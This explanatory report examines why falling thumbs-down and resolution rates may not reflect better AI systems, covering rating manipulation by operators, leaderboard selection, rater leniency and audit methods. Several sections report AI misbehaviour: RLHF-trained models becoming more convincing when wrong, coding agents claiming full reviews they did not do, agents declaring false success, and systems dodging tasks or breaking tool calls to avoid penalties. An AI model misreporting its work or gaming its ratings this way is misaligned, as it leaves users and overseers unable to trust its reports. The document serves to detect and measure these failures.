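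The replication covers only one of the three setups and doesn't include human raters, so nobody knows whether people would find the corrected model's remaining mistakes more convincing. The programming task has a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that smaller companies may still have this problem. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither choice, so readers couldn't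 tell how much the result might depend on them.

The dispute is mostly about whether the model could have learned to answer correctly. With the shortened stories, the task was nearly impossible, so training on ratings could improve little except how convincing the model's mistakes were. With the full stories, answering correctly was a better way to earn reward. The original study is therefore reasonable evidence about tasks that a model can't do and raters can't check, but poor evidence that RLHF normally makes models more misleading.

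*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a related effect in how models phrase things. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating of 5 to more than 80%, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. In one of its benchmarks, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements) also became more common. Paltering is especially hard for users to report, because checking the statement would only confirm it.

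### Agents that report unfinished work as finished

The models in these experiments are several generations old, but newer models still falsely report success. These false reports matter more with coding agents, which may work for an hour and then give the user a one-page summary. Few users read the full record of what the agent did, because they used an agent to avoid that work.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' summaries with records of their actions. The researchers gave 12 recent models five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems or a collection of mathematical proofs for errors. All the files fitted into each model's working memory, and the researchers asked the agents to describe how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as covered if the agent had read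 even one line that appeared only in that file.

By this generous standard, agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have covered everything or didn't mention the gap. The table gives rounded figures for five of the models.

| Model | Covered every file | If incomplete: admitted it | If incomplete: didn't mention it | If incomplete: claimed full coverage |
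|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

(Gemini refused three of the five tasks, so its figures come from only 40 runs.)

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the researchers' planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. Skipping a file isn't always a failure, since an experienced reviewer may know where to look, but these summaries were hiding real gaps. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 classified what the summaries claimed, so individual verdicts may be wrong, but software measured the coverage directly from the records.

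*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) checked agents' claims against the state of the system they were working in. Among agent designs that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps with a database that shows whether a task is done, came with a claim of success. False success was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed to be done after very little exploration. Language models that graded the runs often accepted the claims because they treated a confident closing message as evidence of completion. An operator who replaces users' clicks with an automatic grader can therefore miss the same failures that users miss, unless the grader checks what actually happened.

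Neither study traces the false reports to user ratings. Both tested finished models and didn't compare training methods. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what graders seem to reward, sometimes making them less honest. That explanation applies to automatically graded coding tasks at least as well as to thumbs ratings. So far, the evidence that thumbs feedback itself can train a system to hide failures comes from simulated users.

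Thumbs-downs are unlikely to correct the behaviour, whatever caused it. At the average rates in the table, 1,000 reviews would include about 133 with an admitted gap and 546 with an undisclosed one. If users pressed thumbs-down on 5% of the reviews with admitted gaps and 0.5% of those with undisclosed gaps, the agent would receive about 9 thumbs-downs. If the developer then trained the agent to admit every gap and changed nothing else, the same 679 incomplete reviews would draw about 34, more than three times as many.

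## How operators can lower the rate without fewer failures

If an operator trained its agent to admit every gap, users would benefit, but the thumbs-down rate would go up. A team that had promised its managers a lower rate would then be tempted to bring it down some other way. Without changing the model, it could change how users give feedback, which sessions it counts, what it counts as a failure, or which results it publishes. Such changes often have good reasons, so it can be hard to tell manipulation from ordinary product work.

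### Whom to ask, and when

An operator can make it slower to leave a thumbs-down than a thumbs-up. Say 60 users a day press thumbs-down and 40 press thumbs-up. The operator adds a required form to the thumbs-down button, and half of the dissatisfied users give up before finishing it. The thumbs-down rate halves and the share of positive ratings rises from 40% to 57%, even though users don't like the system any better. However, a form that asks what went wrong is also one of the best ways to learn why users are dissatisfied.

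An operator that starts asking for details or promising replies could see its thumbs-down rate rise or fall, because it's hard to predict how people will react when they expect someone to read their complaint. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) summarises two studies that disagree about this. Davide Proserpio and Georgios Zervas found that hotels received fewer but longer negative reviews after they began replying to reviews online. They argue that guests are less willing to post a short complaint they can't defend if they expect the hotel to scrutinise it. Judith Chevalier, Yaniv Dover and Dina Mayzlin argue that replies encourage criticism because reviewers think it will have more effect.

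Choosing which users to ask can lower the rate even more. Suppose an operator shows a rating prompt to 1,000 users, and 30% of those who experienced a failure and 1% of the others give a bad rating. If the operator picks users at random and 10% of sessions fail, it gets 39 bad ratings. If it shows the prompt only after the system has marked a task as complete, perhaps 2% of those sessions are failures, and it gets about 16 bad ratings, a drop of 59%. The operator could truthfully say it chose this timing to avoid interrupting people in the middle of a task.

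Copilot Studio's switch for turning off the reaction buttons gives operators an opportunity to distort the figures, and a bonus tied to the thumbs-down rate would give them an incentive, but neither would prove that they had done it. Proof would be something like an internal message telling designers to move the button so that the team meets its target.

### Leaving out the hard cases

Operators also decide which sessions to include in the rate. In an invented example, a customer-service chatbot handles 10,000 sessions, and users press thumbs-down on 5% of failures and 0.2% of successes.

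| Type of session | Sessions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 7,000 | 350 |
| Account problems | 2,000 | 500 |
| Sessions the chatbot passed to a person | 1,000 | 800 |
| All sessions | 10,000 | 1,650 |

The thumbs-down rate depends on which of these the operator counts:

| Sessions in the count | Failure rate | Thumbs-down rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.5% | 0.99% |
| All except those passed to a person | 9.4% | 0.65% |
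| Simple questions only | 5.0% | 0.44% |

The operator has cut its thumbs-down rate by more than half, but the same 1,650 customers still didn't get what they needed from the chatbot. Both exclusions are easy to defend. A person finished the sessions the chatbot passed on, so the support team may already count them, and the account problems may be due to a fault in the billing system. The 0.44% is a good measure of how the chatbot does on simple questions, but it is misleading when someone compares it with last month's 0.99% or presents it as the rate for the whole service.

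An operator can get a bigger drop by changing the denominator. If the average session contains five responses and the operator switches from clicks per session to clicks per response, a rate of 0.99% becomes 0.20%. Both are legitimate definitions of a thumbs-down rate, but on a chart that doesn't label them, the switch will look like a large improvement.

### Counting silence as success

Some companies that sell AI customer-service agents charge for each problem the agent resolves, so the definition of a resolution determines both how much the buyer pays and how good the agent looks.

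Intercom, which makes an agent called Fin, counts a resolution when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the second case an "assumed resolution". Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* similarly distinguishes "hard" resolutions, which usually need explicit confirmation, from "soft" ones. Assumed resolutions are implicit feedback, like the "Resolved implied" sessions in Copilot Studio, but Intercom also charges for them.

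The table shows how this rule could affect 1,000 invented conversations, and what would happen if the option to reach a person were harder to find.

| Invented example | Easy to reach a person | Harder to reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the answer helped | 150 | 150 |
| Leave silently after getting help | 250 | 250 |
| Leave silently without getting help | 200 | 300 |
| Ask for a person | 400 | 300 |
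| Resolution rate, confirmed only | 15% | 15% |
| Resolution rate, confirmed and assumed | 60% | 70% |
| Customers the agent helped | 40% | 40% |

Counting only confirmations misses most of the satisfied customers in the example, because they don't bother to confirm. Counting silence as well is too generous, because it treats the 100 customers who gave up looking for a person as successes. It also rewards the company for making it hard to ask for help.

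Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* sets a stricter rule for counting a messaging agent's conversation as resolved. The customer must have been inactive for 72 hours, and an AI evaluation must have found the agent's response relevant. The last interaction must also be of a certain type, such as positive feedback from the customer. This is better than relying on silence alone, but a relevant answer can still be wrong. For example, a message about a refund can be relevant even if the refund never arrives. Agents' false claims of success have also fooled other automatic graders.

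Zendesk has also changed its definitions. In 2024, it counted a resolution in its older web widget if the bot suggested at least one help article and the customer didn't then start a live chat, submit a contact form or request a callback. A later version of the rule also required the customer to click on an article preview or give positive feedback. The new rule is better, but it would lower the resolution rate of a bot that hadn't changed, so a company that didn't know about the change might think its bot had got worse.

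Definitions can also become broader. Intercom has moved from charging for resolutions to charging for "outcomes", which it counts when Fin completes an action the buyer configured it to perform. Under Intercom's terms for its voice agent, this can include a procedure that ends in a planned handoff to a person. The buyer may want that handoff, for instance if the law requires a human to approve a claim. But outcome rates are not directly comparable with older resolution rates.

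### Who gains from a false resolution

A vendor that charges per resolution earns more from a generous definition of "resolved", and it can also advertise the higher rate. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*, a case study about a company that uses its models, reports an average resolution rate of 51% for Fin. To judge that figure, a buyer would need to know in how many of the resolved cases the customer confirmed getting help.

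Buyers have the opposite incentive, because they pay for every false resolution. In Zendesk's forum discussion *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one customer wrote in 2024 that a bot it hadn't changed was showing about 1,300 automated resolutions in 30 days, many of them false. Its allowance was 210 a month, and it expected to pay over $10,000 more a year. Another customer told Zendesk that its bot's out-of-hours message, which only linked to a contact form, counted as a resolution. These customers were disputing their bills, which gave them a reason to exaggerate but also to look closely. An operator that counts its own thumbs-downs isn't billed for the failures it misses, so it lacks that reason to look for them.

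The billing rule can also affect how staff treat customers. At an event in May 2025, Intercom said that a conversation wouldn't count as a Fin resolution if a human colleague replied after Fin. It corrected this in bosbeest's (2025) thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, saying that such a conversation does count unless the customer asks for more help. bosbeest, who runs a support desk, wrote that he had to watch a stressed customer try a series of wrong instructions and wait for them to click the button for a person before he could step in. If he stepped in earlier, he would pay $0.99 for a resolution that Fin hadn't achieved, and Fin's statistics would be wrong too.

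Buyers can see some of this because Intercom's reports list assumed and confirmed resolution rates separately, but they can't easily see whether the silent customers got help. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked other Fin users about this. According to the post, Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer later reopens the same conversation, but doesn't detect it if the customer emails or phones instead.

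The replies were mostly reassuring. One user had audited Fin several times at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month, and typically found only "a handful" in which Fin had counted a resolution while the customer was still struggling. Even 20 such cases would be 1% of a month's conversations. This user thought that Fin had almost always given a good answer, and blamed customers for not following it or not liking it. That may overrate Fin's answers, because an answer that customers can't or won't follow doesn't solve their problem. Another user, who has worked with several companies that use Fin, had occasionally seen it "resolve" conversations with customers who were clearly struggling, and blamed those companies' configurations.

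These anecdotes come from a vendor's own forum, and evidueMaker was exploring a business that would audit such resolutions. We can't infer the rate at other companies from them. The risk probably depends on the task. A customer who asks how to change a password will soon find out whether the answer works, and may well come straight back if it doesn't. Another poster in the thread raised the harder case of an agent that promises a refund. The customer leaves happy whether or not the refund went through, and the conversation counts as resolved either way.

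Even a confirmation isn't always reliable, because people sometimes say an answer worked and discover later that it didn't. A customer pointed this out in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026) and asked Intercom for a better measure of how often people come back. Intercom has since marked the request as released.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Operators can also run many tests and publish only the best result. The best-documented example in AI involves a leaderboard rather than thumbs-down clicks. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry method to calculate each model's score from these votes. A high position brings a developer a lot of publicity.

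*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the organisers had let a few developers test many unreleased versions privately and choose which score to publish. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March. The researchers found none from academic labs and concluded that only certain developers knew they could do this.

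Choosing the best of several scores helps even if all the versions are equally good, because every score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models to a leaderboard. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is not unusual.

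These margins imply a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer tests two identical models and publishes the higher score, that score will be about 6 points too high on average. With 27 identical models, it will be about 22 points too high.

In practice, the versions differ, and part of the winner's lead is real. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. Releasing the better one is useful, at least to people who share the voters' tastes, but its published score still includes the luck that helped it win. The size of the total advantage is unclear because the paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, and these can't both be right.

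The paper is also limited as evidence against any particular company, because the researchers couldn't see the scores of other developers' private versions and so couldn't check whether Meta or Google had published their highest ones. They showed that these companies had the opportunity, and the incentive is obvious, but they didn't measure how much anyone gained. The organisers' rules also allowed the practice. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses and suggest that the site's problems may have grown gradually from concessions to large developers.

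The researchers also have an interest in the matter, since several of them, including the first two authors, work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of their models less often than its rivals. They disclose all of this in the paper, and the result of the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives.

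An operator could also lower its reported thumbs-down rate by testing many versions of a chatbot and picking the one with the fewest clicks. Suppose it tests 20 equally good versions in 20,000 sessions each, and users press thumbs-down in 0.5% of sessions. Each version should get about 100 clicks, but chance will usually put the count anywhere between 80 and 120. The lowest of the 20 counts will be about 81 on average, a rate of 0.41%. The operator can then announce that thumbs-downs have fallen by 19%, but the improvement will vanish once everyone uses the new version. OpenAI also relied on good A/B results when it launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but those results probably reflected a real preference among users rather than chance.

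Private testing also gives developers more data. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the site's prompts with one version and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. So a developer that starts testing privately to pick the luckiest version can end up training models for the leaderboard.

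### When raters become more lenient

A thumbs-down rate can also fall because raters lower their standards, even if the operator does nothing dishonest. Filippas, Horton and Golden studied this on a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and rate them from 1 to 5 stars. Between 2007 and 2016, the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose on four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals.

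To find out whether the freelancers had got better, Filippas and colleagues compared the public ratings with two other measures of what employers thought.

The first was private feedback. For a time, the marketplace also asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave 3 stars or less in public. Of those who said "definitely not", 28% publicly gave more than 4 stars. Over nine months, employers became less satisfied, judging by their private scores, while their public scores for the same jobs rose slightly.

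The researchers also used the written reviews. They trained software on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the ratings predicted from the text reached only 4.25. The share of the increase that better work doesn't explain is therefore

(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%

The share depends on the method. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gave a figure of "at least 35-45%". But employers also gave more stars over time when they used the same words. Those who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

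Filippas and colleagues explain this with a simple model. An employer who has had a bad experience gives a good rating anyway if

*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*

where *b* is what the employer gains from being honest, Δ*w* is what a bad rating costs the freelancer, and *c* is the share of that cost that falls back on the employer. It can fall back as an angry complaint, or as guilt about harming someone's livelihood.

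The researchers could test this because, in March 2015, the marketplace began to show the average of each freelancer's private scores to other employers. It updated the average only after every five new scores, so freelancers generally couldn't tell who had given them a bad one. The scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written reviews barely changed. Averaged over the whole period after the change, the gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the reviews widened by only about 8% of a standard deviation, but it grew from month to month. If employers had feared only retaliation, their scores should have stayed the same. The scores probably rose because employers didn't want to hurt the freelancers, even anonymously.

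Chatbot users have much less reason to be kind. Nobody loses their income because of a thumbs-down, so *c* is probably close to zero, and Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where people rate products. But users who have grown fond of an AI companion might not want to criticise it, and employees might hesitate to criticise a tool their manager championed. Customers who deal with both an AI agent and a person in the same customer-service conversation may also hold back a bad rating for the AI because they think the person will suffer for it. An operator could exploit this by telling users that a bad rating will hurt its staff.

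Standards can shift for other reasons, though, and those do apply to AI. People who get used to a chatbot's mistakes may stop reporting them, which lowers the thumbs-down rate. Or they may come to expect more and complain about answers that would have impressed them a year ago. The marketplace results also show that a high response rate doesn't prevent the problem, since 82% of employers left a rating.

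### What silence means on eBay

In a 2015 study of eBay cited by Filippas and colleagues, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that dissatisfied buyers often leave no feedback, which partly explains why ratings there look too good. The median seller had 100% positive feedback, and a seller at the tenth percentile still had 98.21%.

If unhappy buyers tend to stay silent, the share of buyers who leave no rating helps show how many were unhappy. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales and receive only positive ratings, the first from 70 buyers and the second from 40. Both have a perfect score, but the second seller probably has more unhappy customers among the 60 who left no rating.

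Fear of retaliation also kept some buyers quiet. According to another study that Filippas and colleagues cite, by Tobias Klein and others, eBay's ratings became more informative and buyers became more satisfied when eBay stopped sellers from giving negative ratings to buyers who had criticised them. This suggests that changing the feedback system can improve the service itself, presumably because bad sellers become easier to identify.

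A missing rating is harder to interpret with chatbots than on a marketplace where 82% of people leave one. When fewer than 1% of users click a rating button, an operator learns very little from one user's silence.

### False ratings from outsiders

People outside the company can distort ratings too. Filippas and colleagues cite research by Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas on restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter had flagged as suspicious or fake. These reviews had become more common, and restaurants used them to improve their own reputations and damage their competitors'. The freelance marketplace is better protected because only employers who have paid for a job can rate it, whereas many chatbots are free to use. Chatbot ratings are also so sparse that a few false ones could matter. In the 40,000 sessions that Hong and colleagues analysed, 65 false dislikes would have doubled the number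 of dislikes. False thumbs-ups would barely change a thumbs-down rate, but they would raise a satisfaction rate that combines both buttons. If the developer also trains on the clicks, false ratings could change how the model behaves towards everyone else.

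## Checking whether a better score means a better system

To find out whether a falling thumbs-down rate means the system has improved, an operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on who clicked. It can review randomly chosen sessions, compare the rate with measures the system wasn't trained on, follow up once the consequences are known, or watch for behaviour that suggests evasion. Each check misses failures that another may catch.

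### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct check is to draw a random sample of all sessions, whether or not users complained, and have people judge whether the system did what the user wanted. This measures *f*, the failure rate, without relying on users to notice or report failures. To avoid the same gaps as the thumbs-down rate, the sample should include sessions that the operator leaves out of that rate, such as those the system declined or passed to a person.

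Reviewers also need to see more than the user did, because someone who reads only a chatbot's messages will believe a false booking confirmation too. Even careful reviewers can become worse at spotting failures. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the share they caught fell from 70% to 52%. If that happened after an update that raised the true failure rate from 10% to 12% of sessions, the audit would show failures falling from 7% to 6.2%.

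An audit can also explain why the thumbs-down rate changed. Suppose a system gets 680 thumbs-downs in 100,000 sessions, and a check of those 680 sessions finds 500 real failures. If a random audit puts the overall failure rate at 10%, there were about 10,000 failures, and users reported 5% of them. After an update, another 100,000 sessions bring 480 thumbs-downs, 300 of them on real failures, and the audit finds a failure rate of 12%. The thumbs-down rate fell even though failures rose, because users noticed or reported only 2.5% of them.

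### How many sessions to review

Detecting a change that small takes a large audit. The operator first has to choose a significance level, which is the probability of finding a difference when there is none, and the power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give this formula for the number of cases in each group:

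*n* = [*z*₁√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *p̄* is their average. For a test that looks for a change in either direction, a 5% significance level gives *z*₁ = 1.96, and 80% power gives *z*₂ = 0.842. To detect a rise in failures from 10% to 12%, the operator therefore needs

*n* = (1.96 × 0.4425 + 0.842 × 0.4423)² / 0.02² ≈ 3,840

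sessions from each version, or about 7,680 in total. At five minutes per session, that is 640 hours of work. Bigger changes are much easier to detect:

| Failure rate rises from 10% to | Sessions per version, 80% power | Sessions per version, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 14,750 | 19,750 |
| 12% | 3,840 | 5,140 |
| 15% | 690 | 920 |
| 20% | 200 | 270 |

An operator that reviewed only 500 sessions from each version would have about a 17% chance of detecting the rise to 12%. It would probably find no significant difference and might announce that the update had done no harm. Gan (2025) explains in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that such a result can mean either that no difference exists or that the sample was too small to show it.

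Small audits are still useful for estimating the overall failure rate. If an audit of 400 sessions finds a failure rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that a service with a 0.5% thumbs-down rate fails far more often than its users report.

It takes many more sessions to detect the same change from clicks. If users give a thumbs-down to 5% of failures and 0.2% of successes, an increase in failures from 10% to 12% raises the thumbs-down rate only from 0.68% to 0.78%. Detecting that difference takes about 123,000 sessions per version. A large service may have that many in a day at no extra cost, but the comparison is valid only if users keep reporting failures at the same rate.

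### Measures nobody trained on

If training taught a system to please users without helping them, its scores on other measures should improve less or get worse. Meta saw this kind of warning sign with version 12, which one reward model rated much higher than its predecessor and another did not.

Some of the twelve reliability metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose could help check whether a better score means a better system, since a thumbs-down reward doesn't target them directly. One measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it runs the same task several times. If the agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both have the same average success rate, but users of the second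 agent can learn which tasks not to give it.

Another metric compares an agent's accuracy under normal conditions with its accuracy when testers make its tools time out or return errors. An operator could use the same set-up to look for false claims of success, since the testers know which errors they caused.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare disaster. An operator that combined the results of all its checks into one number could hide one in the same way.

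A separate measure helps only if it can detect failures that the clicks miss. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update relied partly on thumbs clicks, and public benchmarks did not detect the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues had trained into their chatbots. A good measure can also become less reliable with repeated use. If a team tests 20 versions and always releases the one that scores best on a particular test, the team is optimising for that test even without training on it. The team should therefore keep some measures out of its release decisions or regularly replace the test questions.

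### Following up after the consequences appear

Some failures become visible only when it is too late for the user to give a thumbs-down. To catch these, an operator can ask a hotel guest about a booking after the stay, or check whether a code change still works months later. Where records exist, checking them is better than asking users, who may not reply. A hotel's database, for example, shows whether a reservation exists.

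If only the user knows what happened, the operator can contact a random sample of users on a date fixed in advance. The replies can still be skewed, because users who experienced a failure may have stopped using the product and be less likely to answer. Suppose the operator writes to 1,000 users, 200 of whom experienced a failure, and 40% of the satisfied users reply but only 20% of the others do. The operator receives 360 replies, 40 of which report a failure, and so estimates a failure rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%.

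Following up also misses harm that people never recognise, such as a false belief they still hold, and it takes time. Cursor can release several versions of Composer a day, so by the time an edit breaks something a month later, the version that wrote it has long been replaced. Late results can show that the training reward has a systematic flaw, but they can't help the company decide whether to release today's version.

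### Warning signs in behaviour

Software can count what a system does in every session, so behaviour is cheap to monitor. These changes deserve a closer look when they coincide with a better score:

| Change in behaviour | Possible evasion | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer attempts at edits, bookings or other actions | The system avoids tasks it might fail. | More users want information and not an action. |
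| More invalid tool calls | A broken call lets the system escape a penalty. | The maker of a tool has changed its format. |
| More clarifying questions | The system puts off risky work. | Users' requests have become vaguer. |
| More early endings and goodbyes | The system ends conversations before they can go badly. | Users get what they need sooner. |
| More sessions passed to a person | The system gets rid of hard cases. | A new rule requires human approval. |

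Cursor used this kind of monitoring to catch the drop in Composer's editing rate. Such counts can also detect a change with little data, but only in a behavior someone has thought to count. In Meta's experiment, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version. If the messages were independent, about 1,300 from each version would be enough to detect that difference at a 5% significance level with 80% power.

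An operator can rule out a change in what users ask for by giving both versions the same hard tasks. Suppose the old version attempts 90 out of 100 and completes 40, while the new one attempts 60 and completes 30. The new version has a better success rate per attempt, 50% instead of 44%, but it completes fewer tasks. If it had attempted 60 and still completed 40, it would probably have learned which tasks to decline.

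These counts miss failures that look like normal work. A chatbot that invents a booking confirmation makes the usual number of attempts and ends the conversation normally. A change that affects only 2% of users can also be too small to notice in the average.

### How a new reviewer hid an improvement

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) shows how an audit can mislead. The paper studies Zara, a voice-and-video AI agent that interviews job candidates for the recruitment company micro1. Its evidence comes from paid reviewers and support tickets rather than thumbs clicks.

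Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, using a checklist with nine categories, including delays, interruptions and sound quality. The researchers averaged the category scores into an index. The recordings were of completed interviews, and the paper doesn't say that the company picked them at random, so interviews candidates abandoned may be under-represented.

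One reviewer scored recordings in every batch. A second joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. On the same batches, the second reviewer's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's, a large gap compared with how much the agent changed. The raw average therefore stayed almost flat over the whole period, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for who scored each recording and smoothing out some of the noise, Zhang and Esposito found that reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations between late March and 10 August.

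They could separate the reviewers from the agent because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches:

change in raw average = change in the agent + change in the mix of reviewers + noise

From 9 May to 10 August, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48 standard deviations. The raw average rose by only 0.13 because the stricter reviewer's arrival lowered it by 0.34 (the figures are rounded). The unadjusted scores of the reviewer who was there throughout also improved. However, neither method would reveal whether both reviewers had gradually become more lenient.

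The second reviewer was much stricter about delays, hardly differed from the first on whether the video had frozen, and reported fewer critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session. Subtracting a fixed amount from the lenient reviewer's scores therefore wouldn't have solved the problem. People seem to disagree more about when a pause is too long than about whether something happened.

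The index also failed to reflect important changes. After an update in April, it rose by 0.20 standard deviations even though critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. These figures are rough because they compare only two batches before the update with two after it. The adjusted rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in March to a peak of 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% in August. Some of these failures may have been faults in the recordings rather than in the interviews.

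In a test version that candidates didn't use, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, although the checklist scores barely changed. The checklist didn't cover whatever had gone wrong, which is a good reason to ask reviewers for an overall judgement too.

Audits also go out of date. Much of the agent's movement happened between the three updates the company logged. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new audit, the company's uncertainty about the agent would be as large as the biggest change they had seen around an update. The true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 21 weeks, because they had few batches and most of the unexplained movement came in a single jump.

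### When fewer complaints mean fewer failures

Zhang and Esposito compared the reviewers' scores with an independent measure, support tickets. From May to mid-September, interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The number of interview-related tickets was roughly flat, but technical tickets increased and the number of interviews about doubled. Interview-related tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month.

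Like a drop in thumbs-downs, a drop in tickets is evidence of improvement only if candidates remained equally likely to complain about a bad interview. If 4% of affected candidates complained instead of 5%, tickets would fall by a fifth even though just as many interviews failed.

The comparison with technical tickets removes the effect of changes that affect both kinds of ticket equally, such as a contact form becoming harder to find. It doesn't help if candidates become less willing to complain about interviews in particular, perhaps because they fear that complaining will hurt their application.

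The candidates did change over the summer. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but only 44% for those posted in August. Zhang and Esposito suggest that people without a contact at the company may be more willing to complain, which would have pushed tickets up. This is plausible, but they have no data on it. They sensibly treat the tickets as evidence only of the direction of change. The tickets and the scores both moved fairly steadily over these months, so they could also agree for some other reason.

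The study is a preliminary working paper about one agent at one company. It can't show that the audits caused the improvement, because no part of the service went without them. Esposito is also micro1's chief economist, according to the author list of *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a paper that predicts lasting demand for human evaluation of AI. micro1 supplies people for AI training, so it benefits if companies believe this. The conflict of interest matters less for the finding about the two reviewers, which is a simple comparison and doesn't make the company's evaluation process look good.

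### Can a model grade the answers instead?

Human audits are expensive, so operators may prefer to have a language model grade every session. But a grader can also miss failures, and the share it misses can change. Suppose it flags 80% of failures and 5% of successes. If a new version of the system raises failures from 10% to 12% of sessions, the share of sessions flagged rises from 12.5% to 14%. But if the new version's failures are also more convincing and the grader flags only 60% of them, the share of sessions flagged falls to 11.6%, even though more sessions failed.

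Replacing the grading model can cause the same confusion as hiring a new reviewer. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each version of the model as a separate reviewer. An operator that wants to switch versions should therefore have the old and new ones grade some of the same sessions.

Experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest which failures a grader is likely to miss. Besides real conversations, the researchers used 500 difficult requests, such as software and maths problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model planted errors in the answers by swapping cause and effect, removing a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing the logic. In one example, it removed the condition that limited a delete command to inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account.

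A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised the faulty answers with and without a simulated user's complaint. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

| What the complaint contained | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86% | 49% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What was wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

(The two middle rows come from a smaller sample, and the paper gives lower figures for the small model in one passage.)

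A bare "wrong" is the closest equivalent to a thumbs-down without a comment. It helped the small model by about 10 points and the large one by about 3, which could be chance. More detailed complaints helped both models more, so an operator that keeps the clicks but ignores the comments loses useful information.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one based on the most detailed complaint had fixed the error. Without seeing the complaint, it chose the fixed answer 81% of the time for the small model and 55% for the large one. It did worse on real conversations.

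The judge did much better when it compared an original answer with the copy containing the planted error, choosing the original at least 96% of the time. In this easier task, the two answers were almost identical except for the error, whereas the revisions differed in many ways. Revisions made without a complaint changed the style more often, and the judge seems to have counted a more polished style as an improvement.

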